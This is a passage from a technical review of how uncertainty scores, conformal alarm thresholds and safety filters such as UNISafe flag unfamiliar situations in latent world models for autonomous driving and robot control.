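Most of the scores so far measure how well the recordings support a single step, from the current latent state and action to the next state. To choose between driving on and stopping, a planner compares imagined drives of perhaps two seconds, so it also needs an estimate of how far each may have departed from what would really happen. Berger and colleagues call the first quantity local uncertainty and the second global error.

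The difference lies in how errors pass from one step to the next. Let F be the true dynamics, f the learned transition model, zₖ the true state after k steps and ẑₖ the predicted one. Leaving out randomness, the error one step later is

ẑₖ₊₁ − zₖ₊₁ = [ f(ẑₖ, aₖ) − F(ẑₖ, aₖ) ] + [ F(ẑₖ, aₖ) − F(zₖ, aₖ) ]

The left bracket is the new error the model makes in this step, and the right bracket is the error it inherits from earlier steps. Ensemble disagreement can at best estimate the new error. Suppose a rollout has placed the van 20 m ahead when it is really 12 m ahead, and the model predicts perfectly from then on. The ensemble members agree at every later step, but the predicted distance to the van stays 8 m too large.

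Planners use local uncertainty because they can compute it without access to the true future. This assumes that local uncertainty rises with the rollout's error. A rollout that has drifted far should reach unfamiliar states, where the ensemble members should disagree. This approach has often worked for models that predict physical quantities such as joint angles and speeds.

### Testing the assumption on an RSSM

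Berger and colleagues checked whether it also holds for the RSSM. They used four simulated control tasks with camera images as input: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a cheetah run, making a one-legged robot hop and making a two-legged robot run. On each task they trained models from five random seeds for a million environment steps, once with Gaussian latent variables and once with discrete ones. The disagreement score came from an external ensemble of five latent predictors.

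Latent states have no physical units, so the researchers also trained a decoder to estimate the robot's body position from them. They had the model predict 50 steps ahead, ran the same actions in the simulator from the same physical starting state, and measured the average distance between the predicted and simulated body positions. For comparison, they made one-step predictions from latent states that the embedding model kept correcting with new images. Each setting used ten starting states per trained model and ten rollouts from each state.

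| Prediction | Starting state | Error in body position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, no images | familiar | grows | low and stable |
| Imagined, no images | unfamiliar | grows | starts high, soon falls to the familiar level |
| Corrected by images | familiar | stays low | not compared |
| Corrected by images | unfamiliar | starts high, then falls | not compared |

The Gaussian and discrete versions behaved alike. The decoder makes mistakes, but they probably don't explain the growing error, because it stayed accurate on familiar states when images corrected the model.

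In imagined rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per model, the predicted rewards were consistently higher than those the same actions earned in the simulator. The predictions were accurate when the model received images to correct its latent state. An agent that learns from the imagined rewards may therefore reinforce behaviour that works only inside the model.

### How the unfamiliar states were selected

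Berger and colleagues ran the trained models on their usual tasks, without changing the robot or the scenery. They classed the states with the highest ensemble disagreement as unfamiliar and those with the lowest as familiar. They therefore selected the states using the same measure whose later behaviour they wanted to study.

Scores chosen for being extreme are usually less extreme when measured again, so some of the fall in disagreement would have happened whatever the model did. The rollouts from familiar states are clearer evidence because they began with the lowest disagreement. The same effect should have made their disagreement rise, but it stayed low while the error grew.

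The selection also left out every unfamiliar state on which the ensemble members agreed from the start, such as an overturned lorry that the embedding model encodes as an empty road. The experiment therefore shows how high uncertainty can fall during a long prediction, but not how often an unfamiliar scene raises uncertainty in the first place. Uncertainty may also behave differently in rare moments of a known task than in unfamiliar driving scenes, such as those with a flood or a crane.

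### The attractor explanation

Berger and colleagues propose that the transition model pulls rollouts towards regions of latent space that the training data covers well, which they call attractor behaviour. Once a rollout reaches such a region, the five predictors agree because they all learned from many transitions there. Their agreement is justified for those states, but the real robot is in a different state.

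The direct evidence for the pull is a set of plots. For the best training run on each task, the researchers projected the latent states onto the two directions in which they varied most, drew arrows for the typical one-step movement, and laid individual rollouts over the arrows. Rollouts from unfamiliar states bent towards the main streams of movement. The researchers call this analysis qualitative and treat the results as observations, not definitive findings. The Gaussian model's state has 230 dimensions, so points that look close in a plot may be far apart in the other 228.

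They made the same figure for an ensemble that predicts the physical state of a similar running robot. Its rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, and disagreement rose with the error. An invented example with a single state variable shows why the two cases differ. The training data lies around 0, the true state stays at 8, and disagreement is a tenth of the predicted state's squared distance from 0. The latent model halves its state at every step, while the physical model multiplies its state by 1.5.

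| Step | Latent prediction | Error | Disagreement | Physical prediction | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 6.4 | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 12 | 4 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 18 | 10 | 32.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 0.1 | 27 | 19 | 72.9 |

Both models are wrong after one step, by the same amount. Only the physical model's disagreement reveals it.

The cause of this contraction in latent models is not settled. Berger and colleagues suspect it comes from the way variational autoencoders shape the latent space, but they leave a formal account to future work. Training may contribute. It rewards the transition model for matching the embedding model's outputs on recorded images, so the transition model's predictions may resemble encoded recordings whatever the input. A model that predicts a change and adds it to the current state is not limited in this way.

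In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in simulated physics tasks. The error of a model that predicts changes in the physical state grew exponentially with the length of the rollout, while the errors of an RSSM, a transformer and a diffusion model grew more slowly. The researchers suggest that these three gradually lose information about the particular situation and rely instead on general knowledge of the dynamics. The RSSM was still less accurate over 90 steps of circular motion, with a mean squared error of 0.823, against 0.0012 for the model that predicts changes. The study did not compare the models' uncertainty.

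The attractor could also explain the inflated rewards. A trained agent spends much of its time doing well, so the best-supported states tend to be rewarding ones. But the policy was trained inside the model, and such policies tend to choose actions that the model overrates, as Henaff and colleagues' highway experiment showed. That would inflate imagined rewards even without an attractor.

### An illustration: from a flooded street to a dry road

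In an invented example, a car approaches a flooded street at 10 metres per second, and its planner simulates holding that speed for two seconds. The recordings contain wet roads but no floods. On familiar roads, the ensemble's disagreement is about 0.05.

| Time | Imagined scene | What would really happen | Disagreement | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | deep water, badly blurred | the car enters the water and slows | 0.90 | 1 m |
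| 1.0 s | wet road with reflections | the water slows it further | 0.45 | 3 m |
| 1.5 s | damp road | the car barely moves | 0.12 | 6 m |
| 2.0 s | dry road | the car stands in the water | 0.05 | 10 m |

At the start, the embedding model has encoded the flood as something unusual, and the five predictors disagree about what follows. The transition model has never learned how a car moves through deep water, so it outputs the closest match from its training, a wet road. The memory incorporates this state and loses most of what the camera recorded. The predicted road can then go from wet to damp to dry, because each of these is an ordinary change.

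By the end of the rollout, every part of the model is processing a familiar scene. The predictors agree, the decoded image is sharp, and the predicted reward is high because the imagined car has covered 20 m instead of 10. A planner that checks uncertainty only at this point would choose this plan over stopping.

### Evidence from driving models

In the closest driving test, Kwon and colleagues examined whether an RSSM in CARLA retains information about obstacles during imagined steps. They trained a probe to detect an obstacle from the latent state and applied it to 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. The probe's AUROC was 0.85 with the current image available, 0.79 after one imagined step, and 0.71 after 15.

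Disagreement among five transition predictors did not separate the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15. A familiar obstacle should cause no disagreement, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. A better test would check whether disagreement was higher in the rollouts where the obstacle disappeared.

Kwon and colleagues also trained the probe only on latent states that included an image, so some of its decline may come from applying it to imagined states. They acknowledge this and note that they trained only one world model. Their planner avoided none of nine obstacles once they removed the simulator's exact coordinates, but they removed several other aids at the same time. The results are consistent with the predictions gradually returning to an ordinary empty road, but they don't establish that an attractor caused this.

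*Dreamer-SAC* (2026) measured how errors grow in another driving RSSM, in the MetaDrive simulator. When the model started from 512 recorded trajectories and followed the recorded actions, its average error in predicted reward rose from 0.855 at the first step to 3.698 at the fifth. It gave too much probability to severe penalties, such as those for collisions, whereas the model in Berger and colleagues' tests was optimistic. The choice of actions may contribute to this difference, because a policy trained inside a model can learn to exploit its mistakes, while recorded actions are fixed in advance.

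### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

Checking predictions against real observations has the most direct support. In Berger and colleagues' experiment, the error from unfamiliar starting states fell once images corrected the latent state. A car can do this by replacing its rollout with a new one whenever an image arrives. In the flooded street, every new rollout would begin in the water, so disagreement would be high again at the first step, provided the embedding model still represents the flood. But a rollout can't be corrected by images that haven't arrived yet. A car braking from 50 km/h at 7 m/s² takes about two seconds to stop, so at ten steps a second its planner must predict about 20 steps without correction.

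Shortening rollouts limits how much error can accumulate. In *Dreamer-SAC*, an agent trained with five-step rollouts reached a return of 371.4, compared with 285.6 for one trained with 20-step rollouts, even though the longer rollouts produced the highest estimates of future reward. With no rollouts, the agent learned to stand still, so the best length is somewhere in between.

One could also use uncertainty to set the rollout length, as Wu and colleagues did. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained a model on the physical readings of a simulated four-legged robot and stopped each training rollout when five prediction heads disagreed too much. The model's error over 160 steps was 0.389, compared with 0.429 for a model trained with fixed 32-step rollouts, and training needed about 72% less rollout computation. *Long-Horizon Model-Based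 Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) removes the fixed cap and stops rollouts based only on uncertainty. These methods work only if disagreement rises with the error. In an RSSM with an attractor, disagreement could fall because the model has lost track of the real scene, which would let the rollout continue, so a fixed cap is safer.

A planner can instead judge an imagined path by its highest uncertainty. Seo and colleagues do this in UNISafe, whose safety value depends on the worst point along the path, counting both known failures and excessive uncertainty. In the flooded street, with an alarm threshold of 0.5, a planner using the highest disagreement (0.90) would reject the plan, while one using the average (0.38) or the final value (0.05) would accept it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, distinguishes a wrong uncertainty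 estimate from an accurate warning that the planner ignores. Relying only on the final value would ignore an accurate warning.

Adding up uncertainty across steps also preserves an early warning, and it can catch many small losses of information that no single step would reveal. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) estimate how much information each step loses through model error. They stop a rollout when either one step's loss or the running total passes a limit. On a hopping robot described by physical variables, their rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and stayed close to the real distribution, whereas two earlier methods stopped after 10 or 11. Their derivation assumes that the model's average prediction has negligible bias wherever the rollout is allowed to continue. An attractor is such a bias, so the method may not work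 as well on an RSSM.

Wen and colleagues tested whether accumulated trust, the product of the trust values along a rollout, identifies bad predictions. On a cheetah-running task with camera input, they discarded the fifth of imagined steps with the lowest accumulated trust. This removed 32% of the prediction error, compared with 19% when they ranked steps only by each step's own uncertainty. Much of the benefit arises because later steps usually have larger errors. In a test on three tasks, discarding the latest steps worked equally well. When they compared only steps at the same depth, trust still removed up to 23% of the error.

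None of these ways of carrying uncertainty forward has been tried in Berger and colleagues' test with unfamiliar starting states. Using the highest uncertainty along the path would probably preserve the initial warning in that test. It would help little with the rollouts from familiar states, where disagreement was low throughout.

Changing the latent space is the least tested remedy. Berger and colleagues suggest restructuring it, describing states with different kinds of variables, or using more principled variational inference, such as the smoothing that Becker and Neumann studied. They did not test any of these as remedies, although their results show that replacing Gaussian variables with discrete ones is not enough. Kwon and colleagues suggest transition models that follow each object separately.

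*MEND* leaves the world model unchanged and trains a second network to judge whether a predicted state is reachable from the previous one. This network detected wrong predictions with an AUROC of up to 0.80 in two simple navigation environments. In the flooded street, it would be most likely to detect the error at the step where deep water turns into a wet road, because each imagined state after that plausibly follows from the one before.

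### Whether better uncertainty estimates would be enough

Berger and colleagues hypothesise that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot solve the problem and that the latent dynamics may have to change. The distinction between new and inherited error supports this for scores calculated separately for each step, because even a perfect estimate of the new error leaves out the inherited part. The hypothesis is less clearly right for accumulated scores, since a better estimate might flag the step from deep water to wet road, and a running total would then preserve that warning. Their experiments didn't include a score of this kind.

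Wen and colleagues cite this work and agree that a score for one step misses what a rollout carries over from earlier steps. They change how the transition model learns as well as how it reports uncertainty. In 48 rollouts of 40 steps with random actions, the predicted states moved far outside the region of experience in both their model and the unmodified one, which seems to conflict with the idea of an attractor. Uncertainty rose only in their model, where the median passed the 95th percentile for familiar states within ten steps.

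The difference may come from how the actions were chosen. Berger and colleagues used a trained policy, which tends to steer back towards familiar behaviour, whereas random actions keep pushing the state away from it. If so, the policy is partly responsible for pulling the predictions back, and the effect might be weaker with a planner that tries unusual manoeuvres. Neither team separated the policy's influence from the transition model's.

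Hansen and Wang are more optimistic about detection. In their Dreamer 4-style model, each of three runtime scores correlated with the quality of 24-frame rollouts at about 0.80 in absolute value. They attribute the failures to thin data coverage and recommend collecting more recordings where the scores are high. But they pooled sequences from 200 tasks, so part of the correlation may come from differences in task difficulty rather than from a score that keeps rising as one rollout gets worse. Their test of decoding and re-encoding a predicted state could also miss the final step of the flooded-street example, because a state that decodes to a clear image of a dry road should change little when re-encoded.

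## Setting an alarm threshold and what it guarantees

These scores vary continuously as the car drives, so an engineer has to choose the value at which the car should react. A lower threshold catches more floods and cranes, but it also interrupts more ordinary driving.

### How many alarms would be real

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If 1% of familiar moments score above the threshold, the car raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds on average.

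Real alarms are much rarer. Let r be the share of moments that are unfamiliar, d the share of those that the alarm catches, and f the false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule,

share of alarms that are real = d·r / ( d·r + f·(1 − r) )

The table assumes that the alarm catches 90% of unfamiliar moments.

| Unfamiliar moments | Share of alarms that are real, f = 1% | Share of alarms that are real, f = 0.01% |
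|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 47% |

If one crane is in view for 3.6 seconds every ten hours, as in the bottom row, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false at a false alarm rate of 1%.

A good AUROC does not ensure that a usable threshold exists. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar moments follow Gaussians with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.90. A threshold with a false alarm rate of 1% catches only about 30% of unfamiliar moments, and one with a false alarm rate of 0.01% catches about 3%.

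Engineers can make the car wait for several alarms in a row before it responds. If false alarms at successive moments were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a million and occur about once in 28 hours. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so false alarms can persist. If each has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 360 false alarms per hour come in about 36 runs, and about 29 of those last at least three frames. Waiting for three alarms would then remove only about a fifth of the interruptions and delay every real alarm by two frames.

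Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, accumulate evidence instead. They tested an emergency braking system in CARLA in which heavier rain than in the training data corrupted the estimated distance to a stopped car. For each image, a variational autoencoder produces several reconstructions. Each gets a p-value, which is the share of held-out familiar images with at least as large a reconstruction error. A statistic M grows when many of these p-values are small, and the detector keeps a running total:

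Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln Mₜ₋₁ − δ )

The detector subtracts the constant δ from the total at every step, so one odd object, such as a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, raises the total only briefly, while lasting rain pushes it over the alarm threshold. Across the settings tested, the detector raised false alarms in at most 2 of 108 familiar episodes and missed none of the 92 with heavy rain. The average delay was 18 to 20 frames (0.9 to 1 second), during which a car at 95 km/h travels roughly 25 m. The one familiar episode that Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail lasted seven seconds. If the others were about as long, all 108 add up to about 13 minutes of driving, so even zero false alarms would not rule out a rate of several an hour.

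### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction derives a threshold from held-out familiar data and works with any score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the general recipe, which for an alarm has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate α.
2. Set aside n familiar cases that played no part in training, and compute a score for each.
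3. Sort these scores and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Sound the alarm when a new case scores above the threshold.

Suppose an engineer accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% and has ten held-out drives with scores of 0.11, 0.14, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.24, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45 and 0.52. Then k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so the threshold is the ninth-lowest score, 0.45.

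If the next drive is also familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the eleven positions in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.45 only if it comes tenth or eleventh, which happens with probability 2/11, or 18%. Using n instead of n + 1 would give the eighth score, 0.38, and a false alarm rate of 3/11, or 27%, which exceeds the limit. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, leaves out the + 1 correction and therefore treats its error level as approximate.

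The argument requires no assumptions about the world model or the shape of the score's distribution, but with fewer than 1/α − 1 cases, k is larger than n and no finite threshold gives the guarantee. Limiting false alarms to one drive in a thousand would take at least 999 held-out drives.

The guaranteed rate is also an average over all familiar drives. If one drive in twenty takes place at night, a 5% rate permits an alarm on every night drive and none by day. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to address this by calibrating each group of drives separately, but that protects only the groups someone has thought to define.

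### Why the unit must be a whole drive

The ranking argument assumes that the held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Separate drives sampled in the same way meet this condition, but consecutive frames do not. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a perception model usually trains on shuffled images from many trips and kinds of weather, while a car on a single trip will probably meet only one kind of weather.

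Suppose one drive in twenty takes place in heavy rain, which raises the score of every frame. An engineer sets the alarm threshold using all 360,000 frames from ten one-hour drives. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten drives had heavy rain, in which case the alarm may sound throughout the next wet drive. The threshold is less precise than it would be with 360,000 independent frames, because the engineer has sampled the weather only ten times.

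When the unit is a whole drive, each drive contributes a single number. If that number is the drive's highest score, α limits the share of familiar drives on which the alarm sounds at least once.

### How UNISafe uses the threshold

Seo and colleagues built a threshold of this kind into UNISafe, their system for overriding a robot's actions. They illustrate the need for it with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car must avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the training data never show it entering the rectangle. When the world model simulates a drive into the rectangle, the car in the predicted image jumps out of the hazard to a safe place. A planner that relied on this prediction would accept the drive.

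UNISafe therefore adds uncertain predictions to the set of failures. A classifier trained on labelled examples assigns each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for known failures. The ensemble's Jensen-Rényi score gives the uncertainty u of the transition that led to the state. With ε for the alarm threshold and κ for a positive constant,

margin = min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) )

The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the uncertainty exceeds the threshold. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates a safety value:

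V(state) = min( margin of the state, max over actions of V(next state) )

V is the worst margin on the best path still open to the robot, so disagreement as the imagined car enters the rectangle counts against the whole path. At run time, UNISafe predicts the state a proposed action would lead to. It allows the action if V in that state is above a small positive limit. Otherwise, it substitutes an action from a fallback policy trained to maximise V.

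To set ε, Seo and colleagues take a high quantile of the uncertainty within each held-out trajectory, such as the 95th percentile, and apply the conformal procedure to these quantiles. Using each trajectory's maximum would give a stricter guarantee, but noise in the ensemble's score would raise the threshold and leave too many unfamiliar transitions unflagged.

### Results with the simulated car

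In the first test, the hazard was a forbidden zone more than 0.6 m from the centre line, which none of the 1,000 training drives had entered. Seo and colleagues knew the car's true dynamics, so they could compute which states were unsafe, including those from which the car could no longer avoid the zone. They calibrated every score on the same held-out data. Balanced accuracy averages the share of safe states accepted and the share of unsafe states caught.

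| Score | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states caught | Balanced accuracy | Drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| The same, threshold raised by 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.71 | |
| The same, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 | |
| Total variance (variance of the members' means) | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Largest variance predicted by any member | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
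| Density of latent state and action | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Density of latent state alone | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The density of the latent state performs poorly on its own because the world model tends to predict familiar states even after unfamiliar actions, as in the jump out of the rectangle. The Jensen-Rényi divergence and the total variance perform too similarly to tell which is better.

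Raising the threshold by 0.3 let through more than half of the unsafe states. Lowering it by the same amount caught hardly any more unsafe states and rejected twice as many safe ones. The calibrated threshold was a good compromise here, but the calibration used no unsafe examples, so the procedure doesn't guarantee one.

In the second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 expert drives that avoided it and 50 random drives, some of which hit it. Without the added failure set, the filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting points, with the car pointing towards the obstacle, UNISafe kept 82% of drives safe, compared with 63% without the added set. Over all roughly 10,000 starting points, the figures were 97% and 98%, so the benefit was confined to difficult cases. The benefit also disappeared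 when the training data included 500 or more random drives, because the world model could then learn the hazard from the data.

The car tests were easier than real driving in one respect, because Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the mapped area, where driving was safe but unfamiliar. A real car would not have information about which unfamiliar places are harmless.

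### Block plucking and Jenga

In a more demanding simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe, Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
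| UNISafe, total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe, density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |

Total variance led to the fewest failures, but largely because the robot often did not finish the task. With the Jensen-Rényi divergence, failures fell by half compared with no filter and more attempts succeeded, but the filter overrode over a third of the actions. The drawbacks also depended on the policy the filter supervised. For a policy that imitated recorded demonstrations, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15%, but unfinished attempts rose from 4% to 28%.

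Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that had to remove a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. They replayed 50 recorded attempts in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 82% of replays with a filter for known failures only, and in 8% with UNISafe. Because all the replayed attempts were failures, this test does not measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good move.

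### What the guarantee covers

For block plucking, Seo and colleagues set both error levels to 5%. This guarantees that, with a probability of at least 95%, a new trajectory from the same distribution as the calibration data will have at most 5% of its steps above the threshold. An hour of driving at ten decisions a second could therefore contain 1,800 false alarms and still be within the 5% limit. In the remaining 5% of trajectories, any number of steps may exceed the threshold.

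The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. The Jenga robot's calibration set had only 30 trajectories, and its limit was meant to flag 10% of familiar ones. According to a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates, the real share flagged averages 9.7% for sets of this size but has about a 4% chance of exceeding 20%. They recommend around 1,000 cases, which typically keeps the real share between 8% and 12%.

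Calibrating the threshold bounds false alarms but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar situations the alarm catches. A random number generator used in place of the ensemble and calibrated in the same way would have the same bound, even though it would flag floods as often as dry roads.

Seo and colleagues argue that transitions above the threshold can be "reliably classified as OOD" because they are rare in familiar data. But if unfamiliar transitions are even rarer than familiar ones above the threshold, most alarms are false. For example, if one transition in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the alarm flags 90% of those and 5% of familiar ones, fewer than 2% of the flagged transitions are unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies only to one component, and that a transition classified as familiar may still have a wrong prediction.

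In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found such a case. They trained a DreamerV3 model and a UNISafe filter for a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. This zone poses the same problem as black ice. The ensemble's score was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and stayed below its calibrated threshold until the car collided.

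Their own method adapts while the robot moves. It measures how far the latent state inferred from each new image lies from the predicted one. It then treats every latent state within a certain radius of the next prediction as possible, and acts on the lowest safety value among them. The radius is the 1 − αₜ quantile of past errors, and αₜ changes after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ( α − errₜ )

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest error fell outside the radius and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, as in Cao and Bansal's robot-arm simulations, an error outside the radius lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the radius, while an error inside it raises αₜ by 0.01. In the long run, about 20% of errors fall outside the radius, even if conditions change. After 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second, the share can still differ from 20% by up to 17 percentage points. They also cap the radius, and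 the guarantee for the capped version again assumes exchangeable trajectories.

In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the car steered away in time. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) also adapts during operation, moving the threshold at which the fallback takes over. Its error signal stayed at zero for several steps in the zone because it compares two safety estimates from the same wrong world model. Like surprise, Cao and Bansal's signal comes too late to warn a driver before the car reaches the ice.

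Any system that acts on its alarms can also invalidate its own calibration. If the fallback brakes or swerves in ways not found in the held-out drives, the resulting drive is no longer exchangeable with them. Cao and Bansal list this as a limitation of their method, and it applies to UNISafe too.

### Bounding missed hazards instead

If labelled hazards are available, the same method can limit how often hazards are missed. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot's predicted risk of a spill is high enough for a fallback controller to take over. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, sort the risk scores of n held-out hazards and refuse any action that scores at or above the k-th smallest, where k is δ(n + 1), rounded down.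 A new hazard of the same kind then gets through with probability at most δ. With 598 hazards and a limit of 2%, the threshold is the 11th smallest score.

They tested this on a ball that had to roll through a maze past a block visible only in the camera image. A filter using the world model's latent state accepted 1.8% of all hazards, as intended, but 15.3% of those caused by the block, because the latent state did not represent the block. It also refused 30% of safe actions, and the ball reached 39% of reachable goals, down from 72%. With a separate encoder trained on safety labels, the filter accepted 2.9% of the block hazards and refused 16% of safe actions, and the ball still reached 72% of reachable goals.

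For a car, such a bound would cover only the kinds of hazard someone had recorded and labelled. A bound calibrated on near-collisions at junctions, for example, would not cover a flood, because the flood is not exchangeable with them.

### What an alarm should trigger

UNISafe can halt the robot when even the fallback action leads to an uncertain prediction. In the Jenga tests, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training data. A robot arm can usually stop without harm, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. Sinha and colleagues give a similar example of a delivery drone that responds to an alarm by landing on a busy road. They argue that engineers should design the monitor, the planner and the fallback together, because a robot must always take some action.

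Slowing down is the mildest response. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs 29 m to stop from 20 m/s but only 7 m from 10 m/s, and it also captures more images before reaching the problem at the lower speed. But slowing down is not enough on its own. The Waymo car slowed for flood water and then drove on. A car also needs a rule for when to stop.

Stopping safely often means reaching the hard shoulder first. If the car plans that manoeuvre with the same world model that triggered the alarm, it relies on predictions that may be unreliable. Sinha and colleagues note that fallbacks may need redundant or different sources of information. For a car, this could mean a simple radar-based controller.

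If a driver needs five seconds to understand the situation before taking over, a car at 25 m/s travels 125 m in that time. An empty robotaxi has nobody on board to take over.

The right response also depends on how many alarms are real. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, responding is worthwhile when

p × harm avoided > (1 − p) × cost of an unnecessary response

When only 0.9% of alarms are real, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the harm avoided in a real case is at least about 110 times the harm caused by responding to a false alarm. Easing off the throttle could meet that condition, but an emergency stop in fast traffic would not. A car could therefore use a low threshold for slowing down and a much higher one for stopping.

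### Judging the whole system

Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how well the whole robot copes, because the same detector error can be harmless or disastrous depending on the situation. Missing a distant, unfamiliar bird matters less to a drone than missing a nearby tree.

In Seo and colleagues' first car test, two scores had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.92 for the density of latent state and action and 0.93 for the total variance, but 77% of drives stayed safe with the density score and 94% with the variance. Cai and Koutsoukos's detector flagged all 105 simulated drives in which misleading lines on the road were meant to cause a crash, but only 69 of those drives ended in one. The alarms in the other 36 were correct as novelty detection, but the car would have avoided a crash without help.

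Tests of the whole system also have drawbacks. Their results apply to one combination of policy, fallback and environment, as the unfinished block-plucking attempts show. Serious failures are also so rare on real roads that measuring them takes a great deal of driving. Tests of the detector alone need fewer resources and can eliminate weak scores early. But to justify using an alarm in a car, developers would have to drive the same routes with and without it and compare collisions, unfinished trips and unnecessary interventions per hour.

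## How well these scores flag unfamiliar situations in driving tests

Comparing drives on the same routes with and without an alarm takes a lot of driving, so researchers often test detectors on recordings instead. They replay a drive, compute a score for every image and check whether the score rose before the car crashed or left the road. Much of this work dates from 2019 to 2024 and concerns small networks that do little more than steer. Its absolute numbers are out of date, but it is still useful for comparing reconstruction error, ensembles and dropout, because researchers tested all three on the same simulated roads. None of the models was a full RSSM, so each result applies to at most one part of a variational world model.

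### Reconstruction error in bad weather

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, a monitor that runs beside the network that steers the car. Its autoencoder learns to reconstruct camera images from normal drives. During driving, SelfOracle averages the reconstruction error over the last few images and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold. In RSSM terms, this tests the embedding model and decoder on single images, without memory, actions or a transition model.

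Three steering networks had learned from human driving in sunshine. Each drove three tracks in the Udacity simulator in sun, rain, snow and fog, through a day-night cycle, and through that cycle combined with each kind of bad weather. An alarm counted as correct only if it sounded in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The researchers did not score the last few seconds before a failure or the first few after it. An alarm in any other scored window counted as false, even in unfamiliar weather such as snow. The test therefore measures how well reconstruction error predicts failure rather than how well it detects unfamiliar weather.

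Stocco and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to the errors on the training images and set the threshold at the value that 5% of errors on familiar images should exceed.

| Autoencoder | AUROC | Failures predicted | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 0.924 | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| One hidden layer, not variational | 0.907 | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
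| Recurrent, predicts each image from earlier ones | 0.915 | 10% | 0.7% | 0% |

The autoencoder with a single hidden layer did almost as well as the variational one, so variational training contributed little here. The recurrent version ranked windows about as well as the others, but its fitted threshold was so high that it missed nine in ten failures.

In sunshine, a false alarm in 4.6% of three-second windows amounts to about 55 an hour. With a stricter threshold, meant to allow false alarms in 1% of windows, the variational version raised only two or three an hour but predicted 56% of failures instead of 77%.

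In the changed conditions, only 28% of the score's alarms at the looser threshold preceded a failure. Its performance barely declined when the alarm had to come as much as six seconds in advance. This surprised Stocco and colleagues, who suggest it happened because the tracks nearly always contained some bad weather. The score may have predicted failures mainly by detecting weather in which failures were common, which would not help it flag a crane on a clear day.

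### Disagreement between steering networks

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout in the same simulator. Each ensemble member was a copy of DAVE-2, a small steering network designed by NVIDIA, with its own random starting weights. The ensemble's score was the variance of its members' steering angles. This measures disagreement about what the car should do, whereas disagreement in an ensemble of transition models is about what will happen next.

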